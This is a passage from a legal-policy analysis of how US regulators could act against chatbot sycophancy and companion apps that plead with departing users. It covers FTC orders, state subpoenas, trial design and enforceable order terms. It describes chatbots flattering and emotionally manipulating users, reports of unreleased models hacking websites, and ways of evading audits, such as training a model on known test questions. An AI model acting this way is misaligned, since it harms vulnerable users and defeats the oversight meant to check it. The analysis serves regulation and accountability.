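Narrower statutes avoid this problem. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires sellers of recurring subscriptions to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC can seek refunds and penalties for violations, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscriptions. A companion app that obstructed cancellation with pleas from the user's "partner" might break this law, but flattery alone would not. States can usually seek penalties under their own statutes, which gives them a clear advantage in cases about flattery.

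### The proposed policy statement on AI answers

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how its deception authority applies to state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which came out in July and was open for public comment until the end of that month. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final statement would not bind anyone, although TechFreedom cited a federal advisory body's warning that companies sometimes feel they must comply with such statements anyway.

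The FTC draft's theory of undisclosed steering could reach a model tuned for retention. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job does not expect it to give the answer most likely to bring them back. The draft treats a profit motive the same as a political one and says that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate. Both points would help a deception case against a company that knowingly concealed that its model flattered people.

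According to Sayyed, the draft distinguishes steering from errors caused by the technology's limits. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was such an error because nobody had wanted it. The FTC could answer that rewarding a model for user approval is a design choice, and that continuing to do so after the effects are known is steering.

The draft is otherwise a weak basis for a case against sycophancy. It takes no position on unfairness, and it concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once in ways that users expect. Disclosure also cures deception, so a company could prominently announce that it trains on users' approval and keep flattering them. Under the unfairness test, a court would still have to decide whether the announcement gave people a practical way to avoid the injury.

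Groups that disagree about much else oppose the FTC's proposed policy statement. Szóka and colleagues recall that in 2004 the FTC declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it could not do so without judging the news. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, disputes that a company could deceive consumers by obeying a state AI law. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC equates removing bias from a model with making it less accurate. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) is more sympathetic, and describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for medical, legal and financial help.

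The criticism most damaging to a future flattery case concerns the draft's politics. Sayyed observes that its examples of improper steering all lean in one ideological direction. The three digital-rights groups add that a motive to suppress speech can itself make government action unconstitutional. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that a federal court had found that an FTC investigation of a transgender health non-profit violated the First Amendment. A company facing a flattery charge from the same leadership could claim that the agency really objected to its model's politics. That claim would be hard to sustain if the charge were about a chatbot pleading with users not to leave, because those pleas have no political content.

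The draft could also be used to challenge state laws. In it, the FTC argues that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with the federal scheme, and it gives a Colorado law as an example. A company might try the same argument against Washington State's limits on excessive praise for minors. The argument should fail, because less flattery would tend to make answers more accurate, and because a company can usually obey a state law and tell its users that it has done so.

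## The evidence a regulator needs and the order it could seek

A regulator that challenges a chatbot's pleas to users who are leaving has a fair chance of overcoming a free-speech defence, but it still has to prove its case, and the company holds most of the evidence. The table lists what the regulator would need for each part of the unfairness test.

| Part of the test | Fact to prove | Best source | Weakness a defendant would attack |
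|---|---|---|---|
| Act or practice | The chatbot regularly behaves this way and the company could stop it | Training objectives, launch-review records and an outside audit | An auditor's scripted chats may not resemble real ones |
| Causation | More people came to harm than would have done without the practice | A randomised comparison, including the company's own A/B tests | Most A/B tests are short and measure use, not harm |
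| Substantial injury | Users lost money, health or work | Complaint logs, checked against billing and medical records | People who complain are not typical users |
| Users could not foresee the injury | They did not know how the chatbot would behave | User surveys and the company's marketing | The company published a warning, and survey answers depend on the wording |
| Users could not escape it | They tried to leave or change the settings, and failed | Random samples of chats, and records of who used the settings | Many users did leave |
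| Benefits do not outweigh it | Users would lose little without the practice | A/B tests on retention, read alongside surveys of users who know about the practice | Users returned more often to the version with the practice |
| Burden of a remedy | Removing the practice would cost little | Records of fixes the company considered and rejected | The fix may have made the chatbot worse in other ways |

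Suppose a regulator alleges that a companion app pleads with users who say goodbye and then offers them a $5 upgrade. An outside audit could establish the practice within days, since 200 scripted conversations per app were enough for De Freitas and colleagues. The rest of the case depends on the company's files, starting with its billing and refund records.

Launch-review records are probably the most valuable source of evidence. A memo comparing the plea with a friendly goodbye could show that the company knew what the plea did, had an alternative ready, and expected to lose nothing but some return visits by switching to it. The memo could also help the company if it shows that reviewers rejected the friendly goodbye because test users found it curt, which would be evidence that the plea had a benefit.

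Complaint logs will miss some of the harm, because the farewell tactic that best kept users chatting provoked little resentment. A random sample of chats corrects for this if the regulator draws it.

A survey can test what users understood without asking them to judge the product in hindsight. The regulator could ask people how often they expect the chatbot to correct them when they are wrong, then measure how often it does. If it corrects them much less often than they expect, that would be good evidence that users could not foresee the flattery.

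### What investigators have demanded so far

The most detailed demand for information came in September 2025, when the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers general assistants as well as companion apps, because it defines an AI companion as a generative program that can simulate human communication by offering, for example, emotional support, advice or entertainment. Several of its 23 requests match rows of the table. Companies must describe any feature that was designed to make chats longer or more frequent, or that had that effect. They must list the safeguards they considered before launch, explain why they rejected any, and give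 the job title of whoever approved each version. They must also hand over research, including A/B tests, and concerns that employees raised. For settings meant to reduce harm, they must report how many people opted in, which would help show whether users could realistically protect themselves.

None of the 23 requests mentions sycophancy. The order asks about any "actual or potential adverse effect" of a chatbot's output, but a company that doesn't consider flattery adverse may say little about it.

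The order covers only the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily minutes for each age group. These figures are more informative than an average, but they would not reveal a problem confined to the heaviest 1 per cent of users. A regulator looking for dependence should also ask for the 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

The study is mainly about children. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cites media reports of companion chatbots that told children how to carry out violent acts or engaged them in obscene role-play. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) adds reports that employees might have warned their companies about deploying chatbots without enough protection for young users. The results will therefore cover adults' experience of flattery only if the companies' answers happen to include it.

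Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that data was already arriving and that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years and that the FTC had kept the list of companies short to finish sooner. He also said, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." An FTC case over chatbot design therefore looks unlikely before the report comes out.

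The report may not identify which company did what, either. Under the order, the FTC will publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers might learn that some companies train their chatbots on retention without learning which ones. To sue one of them, the agency would probably open a separate investigation, as Meador anticipated.

State attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for documents on user engagement and retention, minors and seniors, health data and "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). eWeek reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the subpoena for 42 states. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) refers only to "several states",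 and none of the dozen attorneys general the agency contacted had replied. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

The FTC's newest demands are part of a law enforcement investigation, but they seem to be about a different subject. The agency confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential safety risks (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

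On 14 October the FTC sent each of the two companies a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and links them to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites. Twelve days later, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. None of these reports mentions flattery or emotional dependence. The marketing materials could still support a deception claim if a company promised that its chatbot was safe for vulnerable users.

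As of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor the coalition of states appears to have published any findings from these inquiries.

### An experiment that could settle causation

Documents can show what a company knew, but they are weak evidence that a practice made people ill. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the company randomly assigned adult users to either the current model or a version without the challenged practice. Warmth, memory, price and everything else would stay the same.

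This design avoids part of the ethical problem with testing a suspected danger, because nobody receives anything worse than the product they already use. But the company would knowingly leave half the participants exposed to that danger, so an independent board should be able to stop the trial. Excluding people who show signs of a crisis would make the trial safer but less useful, since they are the users most likely to be hurt.

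The researchers would have to choose their main outcomes and publish them before the trial began. If they tested five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, they would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the practice had no effect. A company that chose its main outcomes after seeing the results could report only the reassuring ones. Three outcomes would cover most of the injuries discussed earlier: a well-being score, severe psychiatric crises, and purchases that users later regretted.

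Six months would be a sensible minimum for the trial, since the randomised trials so far have lasted weeks and dependence may take longer to form. The researchers would also need to keep in touch with people who quit the app. If the practice drove the unhappiest users away and the researchers lost track of them, the remaining users would look healthier than the original group was.

Chat logs alone would be a poor measure of crises, because a more flattering model might lead people to confide more. Messages about suicide could then increase even if nobody had become more suicidal. Surveys and medical records, used with participants' consent, would guard against that mistake.

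### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For a rare event that affects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates. Suppose 0.15 per cent of users would have a crisis without the practice and 0.20 per cent with it. The bracket is then about 0.0035 and the squared difference is 0.00000025, so each group needs about 110,000 people. The groups must be this large because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference.

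Detecting a change of d standard deviations in an average score takes 2 × 7.85 ÷ d² people per group, so detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group.

| What the trial has to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A change of 0.1 standard deviations in well-being | 1,600 |
| A change of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being | 6,300 |
| A rise in crises from 0.15% to 0.20% | 110,000 |
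| The same rise, if the researchers miss half of all crises | 220,000 |
| The same rise, if only half of users ever encounter the practice | 410,000 |

These numbers would be enough only if everyone finished the trial. If 63 per cent dropped out, as happened in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, the smallest trial would have to start with about 4,300 people in each group.

A university could run the well-being trial, which would need 3,200 people to finish it. The largest chatbot trial described earlier had 2,028. No university could run the trial of crises, because it couldn't recruit 220,000 people or change the model they use. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the trial would need about one in 3,600 of them, and the company already assigns users to different versions at random in its A/B tests. Only a large company can run this trial, since a companion app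 with 50,000 users couldn't detect a harm this rare even if it enrolled them all.

Even if a trial found exactly the same rate of crises in groups of 110,000 people each, the result would still be compatible with a true rise of about 0.03 percentage points, or roughly 260,000 people among 800 million users. A company could fairly cite such a result as evidence that the practice does not cause a large increase in crises, but not as proof that it harms nobody.

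In its 6(b) order, the FTC asks for existing research and does not require anyone to run a new trial. An investigator could get some of the evidence a new trial would provide by demanding the lists of who received which version in past A/B tests and comparing the groups' refunds, cancellations and crisis flags. The comparison would be limited for the April 2025 GPT-4o update because OpenAI soon gave the new version to everybody. It would be more informative for a feature that a company had withheld from some users for months.

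The regulator has the burden of proof, so a company's refusal to run the trial would not prove that its product causes harm. But the refusal would weaken any argument that the regulator should have produced better data, especially if the company had tested the same feature on millions of people to see whether it kept them online.

### Why *LabMD* requires a specific order

If the regulator wins, its order must specify exactly what the company has to stop doing. The FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, required a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, but gave no further guidance on what that meant, according to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018). The Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce the order, saying that it "contains no prohibitions" and held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", as quoted by TeachPrivacy.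 The court wrote that prohibitions "must be stated with clarity and precision", as quoted in Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order*.

The order must be precise because the penalties for violating it can be large. According to *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), a company that violated a final FTC order could at the time owe up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. If each farewell message the order prohibited counted as a separate violation, 10,000 of them could in theory cost the company about $415 million. Imposing that penalty would be unfair if the company could not have known what the order prohibited.

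The court also wrote that if the FTC had challenged only the file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer, "a narrowly drawn and easily enforceable order might have followed", requiring the company to prevent such installations. But the agency challenged LabMD's security as a whole. An order to maintain "a programme reasonably designed to prevent emotional manipulation" would repeat that mistake. An order requiring "third-party guardrails", Law360's phrase for part of Florida's request against OpenAI, might also repeat it unless the order defined them. *LabMD* does not bind Florida's court, but OpenAI could make the same objection there.

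The ruling binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a chatbot company based elsewhere could probably still rely on it. A company can challenge an FTC order in any federal appeals court whose territory includes a place where it used the practice, and people use ChatGPT in all three states.

Specific wording also helps the FTC act against other companies. Once the agency has won an administrative case and issued a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, although they may dispute the facts and the finding of unfairness. This would reduce the risk that an order against one company sends its users to a more manipulative rival. This approach works only if the first order describes the practice clearly enough for other companies to recognise it, and it does not apply to settlements.

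### Four terms and how a company could evade them

The wording in this table is illustrative, and so is the 5 per cent limit.

| Subject | Possible wording | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodbyes | After a user says they are leaving, the chatbot must not ask them to stay, express distress or hint at something left unsaid | Scripted farewells from unannounced test accounts |
| Training | The company must not reward or select a model for time spent, messages sent or return visits | Reward settings and launch records, with a sworn statement from a named officer |
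| Testing | Before it changes a model, its instructions or its memory, the company must run the specified test, and must not release a version that sides with both parties in more than 5 per cent of disputes | Repeating the test on the released version |
| Audits | Every three months, an auditor whom the regulator has approved must run these checks and send it the results | Comparing the auditor's results with the regulator's own |

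The term on goodbyes is the easiest to enforce. A language model will occasionally produce almost any output, so the order should set a maximum rate of pleas instead of requiring that there be none. If 3,000 scripted farewells produced no plea, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.1 per cent. The 200 farewells in the published audit were too few to show this, because Flourish's result of no pleas is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 per cent.

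A company could obey this term and still manipulate people by making the plea at another time or in another form. The chatbot might raise a tempting new subject as soon as the user's replies became short, before any goodbye, or send a notification an hour later saying that it felt lonely. An animated companion could look heartbroken without speaking. The definition of "output" in the 6(b) order offers a partial solution, because it includes illustrations, actions and messages sent by other means to bring a user back. An order against the company could use the same definition and ban such messages for 24 hours after a goodbye. Pleas that come before the goodbye are harder to forbid, because raising new subjects is also part of good conversation.

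This term needs one exception. A suicidal user's goodbye may mean that they intend to die, and a chatbot that replied only "take care" could do serious harm. The order should let the chatbot urge the user to contact a crisis line or someone nearby. To stop the company from disguising ordinary pleas to stay as concern, the order could limit the exception to wording approved by the regulator.

A ban on training for retention is easier to get around. A company could reward something that predicts return visits, such as thumbs-up ratings or a "satisfaction" score. It could also leave retention out of training and use it to choose between finished models. If ten candidate versions varied at random in how well they kept users, the best would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The draft wording therefore covers selection as well as reward. Many small companion apps build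 on models from other companies, and their owners could truthfully swear that they had trained nothing. For them, the term should cover the choice of supplier and the instructions given to the model.

A more basic problem with the ban is that a company could comply fully and still produce a chatbot that flatters users. OpenAI blamed thumbs-up ratings, not time spent, for the flattery in its 2025 update. Forbidding the use of ratings as well would remove one of the main ways a company learns that an answer was wrong or useless. Testing the finished model for flattery deals with the problem more directly, whatever its cause.

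The test could present the same dispute to the chatbot from each side, as in the sisters' quarrel. An order to "test for sycophancy" would probably be too vague under *LabMD*, so the order should specify the test, the number of disputes and the passing score. With 1,000 disputes and a true failure rate of 5 per cent, the measured rate would usually fall within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The order should also limit how often the chatbot blames both sides.

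Once a company knows the questions, it can train the model to pass them. It can also test only single answers, which would miss flattery that develops over weeks of conversation, or avoid the test by claiming that a change is too minor to count as a new version. The 6(b) order asks about updates with "materially different or improved features, capabilities, accuracy, or reliability", and a company might argue that a friendlier tone is none of these. The draft wording avoids that argument by covering any change to the model, its instructions or its memory, but it also requires a test for every trivial edit. Secret questions, long conversations and monthly repeats on the live product would make the other two evasions harder.

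Of the four terms, a court is most likely to question outside audits, because they require the company to do something instead of forbidding an act. Audits are easier to defend if they check compliance with the other three terms than if they inspect the chatbot's safety in general. A company that settles can agree to audits that a judge might not impose.

An auditor who depends on the company for fees and access may not investigate thoroughly. The company could choose which chats the auditor reads, or supply a better-behaved version of the model through a special account. Unannounced accounts, which the auditor opens as any customer would, make that substitution difficult. They also protect privacy, since the auditor can check farewells and flattery without reading anyone's real conversations. But the auditor cannot use them to see how the chatbot treats someone who has used it for a year.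 That would require chats from users who have agreed to share them.

A company could also try to escape all four terms by selling the chatbot. The states saw a similar risk in Character.AI's sale. An order should therefore bind any buyer as well as the company that built the chatbot.
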